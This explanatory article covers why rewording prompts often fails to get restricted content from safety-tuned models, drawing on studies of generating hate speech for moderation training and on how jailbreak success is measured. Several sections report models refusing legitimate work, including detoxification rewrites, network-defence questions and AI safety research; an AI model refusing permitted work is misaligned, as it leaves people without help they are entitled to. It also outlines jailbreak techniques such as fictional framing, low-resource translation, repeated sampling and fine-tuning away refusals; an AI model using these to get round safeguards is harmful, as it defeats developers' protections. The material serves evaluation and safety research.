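# Why prompt engineering alone often fails to get restricted content from safety-tuned language models

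## What do prompt engineering and refusal training each change?

Prompt engineering means changing the text given to a language model in order to change what the model writes. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Developers use it to withhold restricted content, which is anything they have decided the model should not produce, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. A model trained this way is called safety-tuned, and nearly every well-known chatbot runs on one. Some people who try to get restricted content from these models want to misuse it, while others are testing the model or need samples of abuse to train moderation software. They usually start by rewording the request, but the model often still refuses, partly because rewording changes only the input and does not undo the changes that refusal training made to the model.

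### How a prompt becomes a reply

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again to get the next one. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce different replies.

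Two things determine the probabilities. One is the text so far. The other is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that stay put while people use the model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses the usual notation for the probability of the next token:

$$\pi_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the reply so far, and $y_t$ for the next token. Rewriting a prompt changes $x$ but not $\theta$.

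Changing $x$ can still change the output a great deal. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,565 papers on prompting, gives the example of a prompt that pairs the English word "Night" with "Noche" and then ends with "Morning". The prompt contains no request for a translation, yet the pattern makes a Spanish word the likely continuation. Without the first pair, the same weights would probably produce something else. Researchers call this in-context learning, although Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" can mislead. The model may well have picked up Spanish during training, in which case the prompt only specifies which of its existing skills to use.

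People who need many similar outputs write a prompt template, a reusable frame with a slot for the part that varies. *ToxiLab* (2024), a study of how well open models write toxic text for training moderation software, describes the kind that matters most for restricted content. Its three parts are a role, a requirement and few-shot examples. As a harmless example, a school librarian might use such a template to get short descriptions of new books. The role tells the model to write as a primary school librarian. The requirement states the task and how specific the output should be, in this case two sentences for nine-year-olds about the book named in the slot, without the ending. The few-shot examples are three descriptions the librarian wrote last year for the model to imitate. Without the role, the model may use harder words, and if the requirement is looser, it may write a page.

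Schulhoff and colleagues define prompt engineering as the repeated revision of such a template. The librarian runs it on a batch of books, judges the results, edits the template and runs it again. This usually works because the model's weights already let it write decent book descriptions, and the edits only have to steer it towards them. The weights may also let it write restricted content, but training has made refusal the likely response to such requests, and the edits have to overcome that.

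### From a pretrained model to a safety-tuned one

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering or declining questions. It has also processed plenty of material that its developer would not want it to repeat.

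The most direct way to add refusals is to show the model examples. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each one with a reply that declines, and mixes these pairs with ordinary questions and answers. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a single pair, the loss in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* comes to

$$-\log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the whole target reply and $\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ is its probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training brings down the average of this quantity over the mixed collection. The loss is high when the model gives the target reply a low probability, so reducing it makes the target likelier. Where $x$ is a harmful request, the target is a refusal. This is the same probability as before, but now the weights are what moves. It is also worth noticing that no term in the formula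 stands for harm. The model receives pairs to imitate, and how far the habit spreads to requests outside the collection depends on what the network happens to pick up from them.

A model can learn a lot from a small amount of safety training. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and trained three open models on the various mixtures. Most of the safety examples were refusals that another model had written in reply to hostile questions. Models trained only to follow the ordinary instructions sometimes complied with malicious ones. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss of general ability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* summarises the same work with rounder numbers, stating that refusals in about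 5% of the training pairs are often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse innocent questions that merely resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds. The models had evidently learned to respond partly to surface wording, a problem developers have been trying to fix ever since.

Preference feedback was the next step. An example shows the model one acceptable reply, but not which of two acceptable replies is better, or whether a needless refusal is worse than a slightly risky answer. So developers ask people to compare replies to the same prompt, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning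 from human feedback. According to *RISA* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT combined example replies with this kind of feedback, and later work applied the feedback to assistants meant to be both helpful and harmless.

In constitutional AI, a later variant, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback replaces much of the human labelling. Direct preference optimisation, another later variant, trains the model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists it among the common methods.

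All of these methods leave the model to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as a weakness. It says that even when a company had a written policy, earlier methods used it only to label the training data and never gave the model the text. A second weakness, according to the paper, was that models had to respond immediately, without time to think through borderline cases. To address these weaknesses, OpenAI trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, to reason about the policy itself.

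The procedure shows how training can move the content of a prompt into a model's weights. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Its researchers put the relevant part of the safety policy into each prompt, had the model reason about the policy and answer, and kept the good results. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

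The approach has spread beyond OpenAI. *STAR-S* (2026) describes a training loop in which a model reasons over safety rules and a moderation model keeps only the samples where it refuses harmful requests or complies with benign ones. Those samples become training data for the next round. Some begin with flawed reasoning that the model then corrects. The training loss excludes the flawed opening, so the model is trained on the correction but not the mistake. OpenAI still uses the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reasoning with helping the company's models follow specific guidelines and resist attempts to get round them.

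The aim of refusal training has also changed. Early training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach suits plainly malicious requests but works badly when the user's intent is unclear, especially in fields such as biology, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one may not. The paper shifts the focus of training from the user's intent to the safety of the output. A recent model may therefore answer part of a request and withhold the rest, which makes it harder for anyone scoring the replies to say whether it refused.

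### Refusal, inability and filters

A chatbot asked for the complete text of a recent novel may fail to provide it for largely unrelated reasons. The model may decline because its developer trained it not to reproduce books under copyright. It may be unable to comply because it never stored the text. Or it may begin writing out the first chapter until a separate program recognises the passage and cuts the reply off. A better prompt is more likely to work against some of these causes than others.

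A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, because safety training mostly does not delete dangerous knowledge. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Pretraining* that "alignment is not unlearning" and that removing something a model has absorbed in pretraining is difficult and perhaps impossible. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. A developer who wants the model to be unable to answer has to act earlier, and *Deep Ignorance* is about doing so by filtering the pretraining data. If the model lacks the knowledge, a prompt with a new role or a firmer tone cannot supply it, though the model may still produce an answer that is fluent and wrong.

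Maini and colleagues also intervened before the usual safety training, though in a different way. For pretraining, they filtered out some harmful web text, rewrote some of it with explanations of the danger, and turned some into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses. They report that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This rate is the share of test requests whose replies are classified as containing the restricted content, whether by a person, a word list or another model. It can fall because a model refuses more or because it knows less, and readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

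Filters run outside the model. Most are classifiers, smaller programs that estimate whether a user's message or the model's reply breaks a rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra as layered, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work on the system as a whole, and later detection of abuse so that the company can act against the people responsible. The post also acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes pause or stop legitimate work. An innocent request may therefore fail because a classifier flagged it by mistake, rather than because the model refused it.

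The layers can also interact. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to set a more conservative refusal boundary for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model itself refuses, but in response to a signal from outside it, so the same prompt may get different answers when sent from different accounts.

Interpreting test results requires knowing which layers of defence were switched on. The OpenAI system card reports tests of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusal training) on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public product, and notes that the results cover only one layer of the defence. Running the same prompts through the ordinary chat service would test all the layers together.

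### Access to the prompt and access to the weights

A user of a hosted chatbot usually writes only part of the input $x$, because the company that runs the service puts its own instructions before the user's text. The company also decides which filters run. The user can reword a request as many times as the service allows, but every attempt runs through the same weights, which refusal training has already changed.

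Control of a model's weights gives far more influence over what it will write than control of the prompt does. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the filters, and train it further, which gives them the same kind of influence over refusals that the developer had when adding them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* cites evidence that fine-tuning and other targeted changes can substantially weaken a model's safeguards, which is about what one would expect if refusal really is a thin wrapper. Some companies offer an intermediate level of control by letting customers fine-tune a closed model under supervision.

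Developers who publish a model's weights plan for attempts to remove its refusals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, states that the models follow the company's safety policies "by default". OpenAI did not assume that this default would survive release, so it privately fine-tuned hostile versions of the larger model to find out what an attacker with the weights could achieve in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Even with OpenAI's own training tools, these versions did not reach the level that the company classes as High capability. They fell short because they lacked the ability, which is a separate matter from whether the published model would refuse.

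## What happened when researchers tried to prompt models into writing toxic training data?

Some of the best-documented attempts to get restricted content out of language models come from people who build moderation tools. A classifier needs a great many labelled examples to learn to recognise abuse. Finding real posts, reading them and agreeing on labels is slow and unpleasant, and *ToxiLab* estimates that doing it at the necessary scale costs millions. If it did not refuse, a language model could write the examples in a few hours.

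Some gaps in the real data are hard to fill even with a large budget. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes moderation models built on Google's Gemma, notes that harmful examples are scarce in ordinary conversations, lack variety, and raise privacy concerns for the people who wrote them. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) adds that some categories are legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. According to the survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), synthetic text also reduces builders' reliance on ethically sensitive material from real people.

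Existing datasets also cover target groups unevenly. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in HateXplain, a widely used set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts, while the ten least common together account for only 2.7%. A classifier trained on such a dataset has few examples of abuse against the rarer groups to learn from. With a template, a dataset builder can in principle request the same number of examples for every group.

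### The ToxiLab experiment

Earlier projects had mostly used OpenAI's GPT models to write toxic text. ToxiLab, a paper released in November 2024 and revised in 2025, examined whether open models could do this more cheaply. It tested six against a GPT-4 baseline: Meta's LLaMA 2 (in two sizes), Vicuna, Mistral, Falcon, Bloom and Google's Gemma.

The prompts gave the model a role (an assistant that writes data), a requirement (a batch of varied entries in one category of harm) and a few examples to imitate. When the results were disappointing, the researchers changed the examples and adjusted how specific the requirement was. They report that these changes had limited success in getting past the models' safety training.

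For two kinds of content, *ToxiLab* gives success rates:

| Model | Political text | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| LLaMA 13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| Mistral 7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Falcon 7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom 7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma 7B | at least 50% | refused |

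The success rate here is the share of generated samples that were valid examples of the category. It is a looser measure than an attack success rate, because off-topic or garbled samples lower it just as refusals do. The researchers wanted at least 60% valid samples, and for hate speech only Vicuna and Mistral reached that threshold. Those were also the only models whose hate speech passed a quality check by human annotators.

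The political column is a rough control. LLaMA 13B produced valid political text at least 85% of the time, so it could evidently follow this kind of template and return text in the right form. When the subject was hate speech, it produced valid text at most 10% of the time. Refusal is the most likely explanation, and the table explicitly records refusal for Gemma.

Bloom's results are harder to interpret. The paper names it alongside Gemma as a model whose safety training led to frequent refusals, but Bloom was originally released as a base model, without refusal training. A political sample has to target a public figure, whereas a hate sample has to demean or threaten people for what they are. A model that tends to drift into bland text could meet the first standard and fail the second, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the model refused.

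### Was refusal the problem?

The researchers concluded that prompt engineering alone was inadequate and named safety training as the main obstacle. Their table supports this for LLaMA and Gemma, but not for Vicuna and Mistral, which produced hate speech at least 85% of the time from prompts alone.

Differences in training probably account for most of the split. Vicuna is built on a LLaMA model, so network design is unlikely to explain the difference between the two. For Mistral, there is independent evidence that early releases refused very little. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training moderation models, reports that the first Mistral 7B complied with so many harmful queries that the collection was short of refusals. Another model had to write 5,200 replies that declined or changed the subject.

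So the complaint about prompting must have been partly about the quality of the text that a model did write. According to the paper, the samples were repetitive and blunt, whereas real abuse is often sly. An appendix counts duplicates in batches written from short samples and finds that roughly 11% of the hateful entries were repeats, compared with about 4% of the harmless ones. These defects would matter a great deal to someone training a classifier, but hardly at all to someone who only wanted to know whether the model would refuse.

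The paper gives little evidence on whether rewording the prompt helped. It reports no success rates from before and after the researchers changed the examples or made the requirement more or less specific, so readers can't tell which change helped or by how much. The appendix compares three versions of the prompt, but by the quality of the resulting data, and apparently only on Mistral, which was already complying. Classifiers trained on the three datasets performed almost identically. The researchers don't report whether any of the versions made LLaMA or Gemma more compliant, beyond a general remark about limited success.

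The rates are also bounds, so "at most 10%" could mean anything from none of the samples to one in ten, and readers can't rank Vicuna and Mistral against each other on hate speech.

### What further training added

In a second stage, the researchers trained Mistral further on human-labelled harmful text and had it generate samples again. They judged each batch by training a small classifier on it and testing that classifier on posts labelled by people. The main score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged posts that really are harmful) with recall $R$ (the share of harmful posts that get flagged):

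$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

After five passes through a training mixture of hate, violence and sexual text, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.534 to 0.835 for sexual content and from 0.608 to 0.672 for hate speech. The score for violence barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.713. The score for self-harm, which was not in the mixture, fell from 0.560 to 0.541.

The gains also depended on the mix of training data. When the researchers trained Mistral on hate speech alone, the classifier's F1 for hate was between 0.540 and 0.590, below the 0.608 achieved with prompting.

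Most of the improvement must have come from better text rather than fewer refusals. The researchers chose Mistral for this stage because it had done so well in the first, and it already produced valid hate speech at least 85% of the time, so it had few refusals left to remove. The GPT-4 baseline, which used only prompts, supports this. Its samples gave an F1 of 0.628 for hate, slightly ahead of prompted Mistral, so prompting a stronger writer also helped.

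Further training did not remove all of the models' politeness either. *ToxiLab* lists "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite" among the retrained models' errors.

### Newer models, same split

The models in that table are old, so later work better shows whether the pattern has lasted. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate speech detectors, needed machine-written hate speech, so it prompted six models about 34 identity groups, first plainly and then inside two known jailbreak prompts. Plain prompting produced 340 hateful samples, about 9% of the replies, though only half the prompts asked for anything negative. The jailbreak prompts produced 3,301 hateful samples from twice as many attempts.

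In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the same jailbreak prompts and added three more recent models. Each model gave 1,836 replies. GPT-4 had produced 312 hateful samples the first time but produced none in the repeat. Two of the added models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, also produced none. GPT-3.5's count fell from 1,079 to 455. The third added model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produced 1,253, the most of any model.

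Like Mistral, gpt-oss has public weights, so the split is not simply between open models and commercial services. Becker and colleagues also planned to run the open models on their university's own computers, where no company's filter would screen the output. The natural explanation for the gpt-oss zero is therefore the model's own training.

The middling numbers are less reliable than the zeros. Becker and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it disagreed with human labels on 12.4% of a sample of 900 replies. The count of hateful samples from OPT, an older Meta model, rose from 310 to 742 although its weights had not changed, and the judge was least reliable on OPT's output. It made no mistakes on the sampled replies from GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. Still, the zeros show only that two old, widely known jailbreak prompts no longer work on those models.

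A different framing can give a very different refusal rate, as Zhang and colleagues found when they built their own dataset of hate speech. They sent three commercial models 3,400 direct requests each, then 3,400 that asked for a fictional character's views, and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases:

| Model | Refused direct requests | Refused with a character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
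| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

All three models date from 2024 or 2025. The phrase search misses subtler refusals, such as outputs that discuss hate speech in general terms or break off to add a disclaimer. A second check on the full dataset found such refusals in another 8.6% of outputs.

The full dataset came from eight models, which gave valid answers to between 12.3% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 99.2% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the prompts. Gemma 2 9B answered 89.7%. Earlier Llama and Gemma models had been very unhelpful in the ToxiLab experiment. Both the models and the prompts had changed since then, so it is impossible to say which made the difference, but the earlier result clearly isn't a fixed property of either family.

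However, a panel of six automated judges rated only 13.9% of the valid outputs hateful. Half the prompts had asked for positive views, but that explains only part of the low rate. GPT-4o-mini answered 70.5% of its prompts, and the judges rated 3.6% of those answers hateful. Even if all the hateful answers came from prompts that asked for hostile views, only about 5% of such prompts produced hate speech. The same calculation gives at most 37% for Llama 3.1. The models apparently often played the character but toned down the opinions. Someone who counted only refusals would therefore have greatly overestimated how much hate speech the prompts produced.

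The template that gave the ToxiLab team disappointing results has worked well enough on a very small model. For *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026), researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a role, a definition of hate speech and two examples, and it generated new hateful sentences. They used detection models to discard the failures, then turned the rest into synthetic audio for training a speech recogniser.

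These studies support a narrower claim than ToxiLab makes. Plain requests for hate speech mostly fail on the commercial models tested, and a template may or may not change that. On several open models, prompting has been enough to produce hate speech, though the text has not always been useful.

### When the work is legitimate

A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse to write abuse, but moderation and safety researchers also meet refusals when they ask models to remove it. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, including replies that completed the rewrite but added a moral lecture.

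The refusal rate depended heavily on the posts. Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral 7B, had the lowest rate of the nine models on one collection, at 3.7%, and the highest on another, at 32.5%. The second collection contained many more names of social groups. Models refused more often when posts were more toxic or were about nationality, religion or political ideology. Every prompt used the same harmless instruction, so the posts the models were asked to clean up evidently triggered the refusals.

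Researchers often handle refusals by discarding them. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which built a multilingual collection of toxic posts paired with cleaned-up versions, trained a separate classifier to find and remove refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study in which models edited social media posts, used another model to detect refusals and dropped those cases from the analysis. This keeps apologies out of the data but may skew what remains. If models refuse the most toxic posts most often, as Im and colleagues found, those posts are the most likely to be missing.

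Telling a model that a request is legitimate does not always help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines requests from people defending computer networks, who need to discuss attacks to stop them. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. When users said they were authorised, the refusal rate went up. The researchers suggest that models treat such statements as a sign of deception, which is plausible because people trying to deceive a model also make them.

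How often researchers encounter refusals depends heavily on the model. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent the same 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Anthropic's models refused far more often than others, and nearly all of the refusals fell under a single reason code. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects the service they used to access the models more than the models' weights. If so, some of the apparent model refusals came from another layer of the system.

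Models can refuse to help with AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety work when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work openly, particularly when its purpose was to make models less autonomous.

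Models can refuse even when asked only to rate a request, not answer it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well commercial models withstand jailbreak prompts. For this comparison, researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI needed models to rate draft test requests for technical plausibility and potential for misuse. They used open-weight models because proprietary ones "frequently refused to provide ratings".

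## What counts as success, and how far can reported rates be trusted?

The studies of toxic text used different criteria to decide whether a model had produced what the researchers wanted. Such choices can affect an attack success rate more than the prompts do. Researchers have to choose a judge, a set of requests and a response budget, which is the number of responses the model may give to each request before the test records a failure. Two papers that make different choices can report success rates of 90% and 30% for equally resistant models.

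The right definition of success also depends on the kind of harm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a harassing message may do harm just by existing, whereas help with a dangerous activity may have to be correct and usable to do harm. A judge that suits hate speech may therefore count far too many responses about weapons as successes.

### Three kinds of judge

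The judge that needs the least compute is a phrase search, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran on their hate speech data. It records a success if a reply contains none of the refusal phrases on its list. It always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can count even a nonsensical reply as a success.

HarmBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, includes a trained classifier built on Llama 2 13B. It takes a description of the forbidden behaviour and the model's reply, and returns yes or no. Some researchers instead use moderation classifiers, which look for harmful text of any kind. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that these are poorly suited to the task because a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can be written in neutral language.

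Content scoring measures how far the reply gives the user what the request was for. The best-known version is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A language model receives the original request, the reply and a set of scoring instructions, and produces three numbers. The first, $r$, is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The other two are ratings from 1 to 5, with $s$ for how specific the reply is and $c$ for how convincing. The score is

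$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 averages the two ratings and puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a reply that does not refuse ($r = 0$), is middling on specificity ($s = 3$) and is fairly convincing ($c = 4$) scores $(3 + 4 - 2)/8 = 0.625$. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings. A reply that does not refuse but is empty, with both ratings at 1, also scores 0.

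A researcher has to pick a threshold to turn scores into a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, so the reply in the example would qualify, but a reply with both ratings at 3 would just miss.

### One set of prompts, three verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues used all three kinds of judge in one experiment. They tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Each method was therefore tested on 150 combinations of request and model. Their classifier was trained on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, scored the content using the StrongREJECT instructions.

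The judges disagreed most about translation. This method puts the request into a low-resource language, one with little training text, and translates the reply back into English.

| Judge | Translation | Average of all eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 20.0% |
| Content scoring | 2.7% | 26.8% |

Phrase matching and the classifier both put translation first among the eight methods. Content scoring put it last.

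The researchers read 50 replies from Vicuna, one for each request, and found the likely reason. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently because it took the prompt for a translation exercise. A translated question contains no apology, so phrase matching doesn't count it as a refusal. It also repeats the request's harmful subject matter, which presumably raised the classifier's risk score. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a reply that gives no specific help with the request counts as a refusal and scores 0.

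The classifier recorded no successes for a method based on fictional stories, while content scoring gave 37.3%, so the classifier is not simply more lenient.

The experiment does not prove that content scoring is right, either. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B's scores against human labels, and the same model helped to write or select prompts for some of the methods. When a method produced several replies, phrase matching counted the request as a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, whereas the classifier saw only one reply, chosen by a separate program. The 31 translation replies leave little doubt, though, because a translated question is not an answer.

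### How the judges compare with people

Souly and colleagues did check their judge against people. Five annotators rated 1,361 replies, which came from four models and 17 jailbreak methods. One of the models had been through extra training to remove its refusals, so that the collection would contain plenty of replies that really were harmful. The researchers took the median rating for each reply, put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared it with the scores from nine automated judges. Four of them show the range:

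| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

A positive error means the judge overrates the replies, and phrase matching overrated them by almost half the scale. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a judge puts the jailbreak methods in the same order as people do and −1 when it reverses the order. Phrase matching had a negative correlation, so picking at random would have been a better way to find the most dangerous method.

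*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a smaller check that supports the same conclusion. Three experts labelled 100 replies. Phrase matching agreed with their labels 62% of the time and wrongly counted 53.2% of the failed attempts as successes. GPT-4, scoring for content, agreed 92% of the time and wrongly counted 4.8%. At its error rate, phrase matching would report success on about half the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

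Content scoring has a weakness of its own. Many jailbreak prompts make the model write a lot of extra material, such as a story or a character's patter, and this can distract the judge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, try to remove the distraction before any judging takes place. Their system, also called JailMeter, uses several copies of a language model with different instructions:

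1. One splits the reply into short pieces, each with a single point.
2. Another picks out the pieces that bear on the original request.
3. Two more rate the selection, one for how well it fulfils the request and one for how little padding it contains. Their comments go back to the selector, which tries again until the combined rating stops improving or the system reaches a fixed limit.
4. A final judge sees only the request and the selected pieces. It records a success if they show that the model understood the request and answered it completely.

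The combined rating in step 3 is

$$Q = s_{\text{rel}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{con}})$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the rating for relevance, $s_{\text{con}}$ is the rating for conciseness, and $\beta$ sets how heavily padding counts against the selection.

Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 labelled replies from GPT-4o mini, after removing any that contained an obvious refusal. JailMeter agreed with the labels on all but nine of them (97.27%). When its final judge was used alone on the unfiltered replies, agreement fell to 87.88%, so the filtering seems to help.

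Accuracy can overstate how good a judge is on this collection, however, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successes. One rival judge, a moderation model, found none of the 73 and still scored 77.88%, the same as if it had answered "failed" every time. Another caught 98.63% of the successes, but fewer than a quarter of the replies it flagged had succeeded.

The ranking of judges also changed when someone else ran the test. Huang and colleagues measured StrongREJECT's accuracy at 80.89% on their 330 replies and reported that it missed about three-quarters of the successes. Mu ran six judges on the same replies and got 93.0% for StrongREJECT. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best at 95.2%. JailMeter did not make the top three on its own test collection. Mu had replaced GPT-4o mini with an uncensored version of a Qwen model so that the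 judges wouldn't refuse. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on both its instructions and the model that follows them, and a good result with one model may not carry over to another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges do little better than chance. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies to plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

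Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the replies. They only labelled replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out nearly all the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their annotators also labelled a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the information was wrong, which is closer to measuring willingness than usefulness. The result is a reason for caution about how judges score borderline replies, but it doesn't mean that they do no better than chance on replies in general.

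Automated judges can also miss successes. For the AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 jailbreak attempts and compared the labels with the combined verdicts of three automated judges. The verdicts matched the human labels on 89.0% of the attempts, but the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. False alarms were much rarer, below 5% for every model, so rates from a judge like this are more likely to be too low than too high.

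### How many responses the model may give

Most attack success rates count requests, not responses. If the budget is 100 responses and one of them gets through, the request is a success. Suppose that each response to a given request has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $K$ responses is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

since $(1 - p)^K$ is the chance that all of them fail. With $p = 0.01$, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, but 90 tries give a success about 60% of the time. The prompt hasn't become any better in the meantime.

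The formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose a test has two requests, one that never succeeds and one that succeeds on 2% of tries. The average chance is still 1%, but the expected success rate after 90 tries is about 42%, because the extra tries only help with the second request. The formula also doesn't fit methods that revise the prompt after each failure, since their tries are not independent.

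Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate, without any prompt engineering. They sent Llama 2 the 50 requests in their original wording and collected 100 responses to each, using the default randomness setting in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under content scoring.

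The 100% means only that every request had at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the responses the researchers inspected were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One researcher estimated the true figure at about 42% from an informal reading, reasonably close to the result from content scoring.

If that estimate is roughly right, this old model's refusals were less firm than a single test suggested. Nguyen and colleagues propose that refusal training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They leave this as a hypothesis because judging 100 responses also creates 100 chances for the judge to make a mistake. They calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and each request gets 50 responses, it would record a success for about 39.5% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

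*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that such errors can distort a comparison of real methods. The researchers multiplied each reported rate by the judge's precision, measured against the human labels. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate, which relied on drawing very large numbers of responses, had the lowest rate after this correction.

Testing each request with a single response can understate the success rate, because it can miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) varied the number of responses from one to five and found that the measured success rate rose with each step, with most of the increase coming by about three. The study used very small models and simple rule-based judges, so the figure of three may not hold elsewhere. If a well-trained model complies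 once in several hundred tries, three responses would almost certainly include no harmful answer.

### Whether the answer is any good

A 2023 paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. It included the opening of a reply that appeared to give instructions for making a bomb. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the replies in full. GPT-4 had not refused, but its replies were generally vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

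Souly and colleagues suspected that prompts which get past a refusal generally tend to make the answer worse as well. This is hard to test on an ordinary safety-tuned model, because a poor answer may come from reluctance or from confusion. So they ran two experiments in which refusal should play no part. They first applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, the model without refusals from their earlier test. They then applied the same methods to harmless multiple-choice questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that did most to stop safety-tuned models from refusing tended to produce worse answers.

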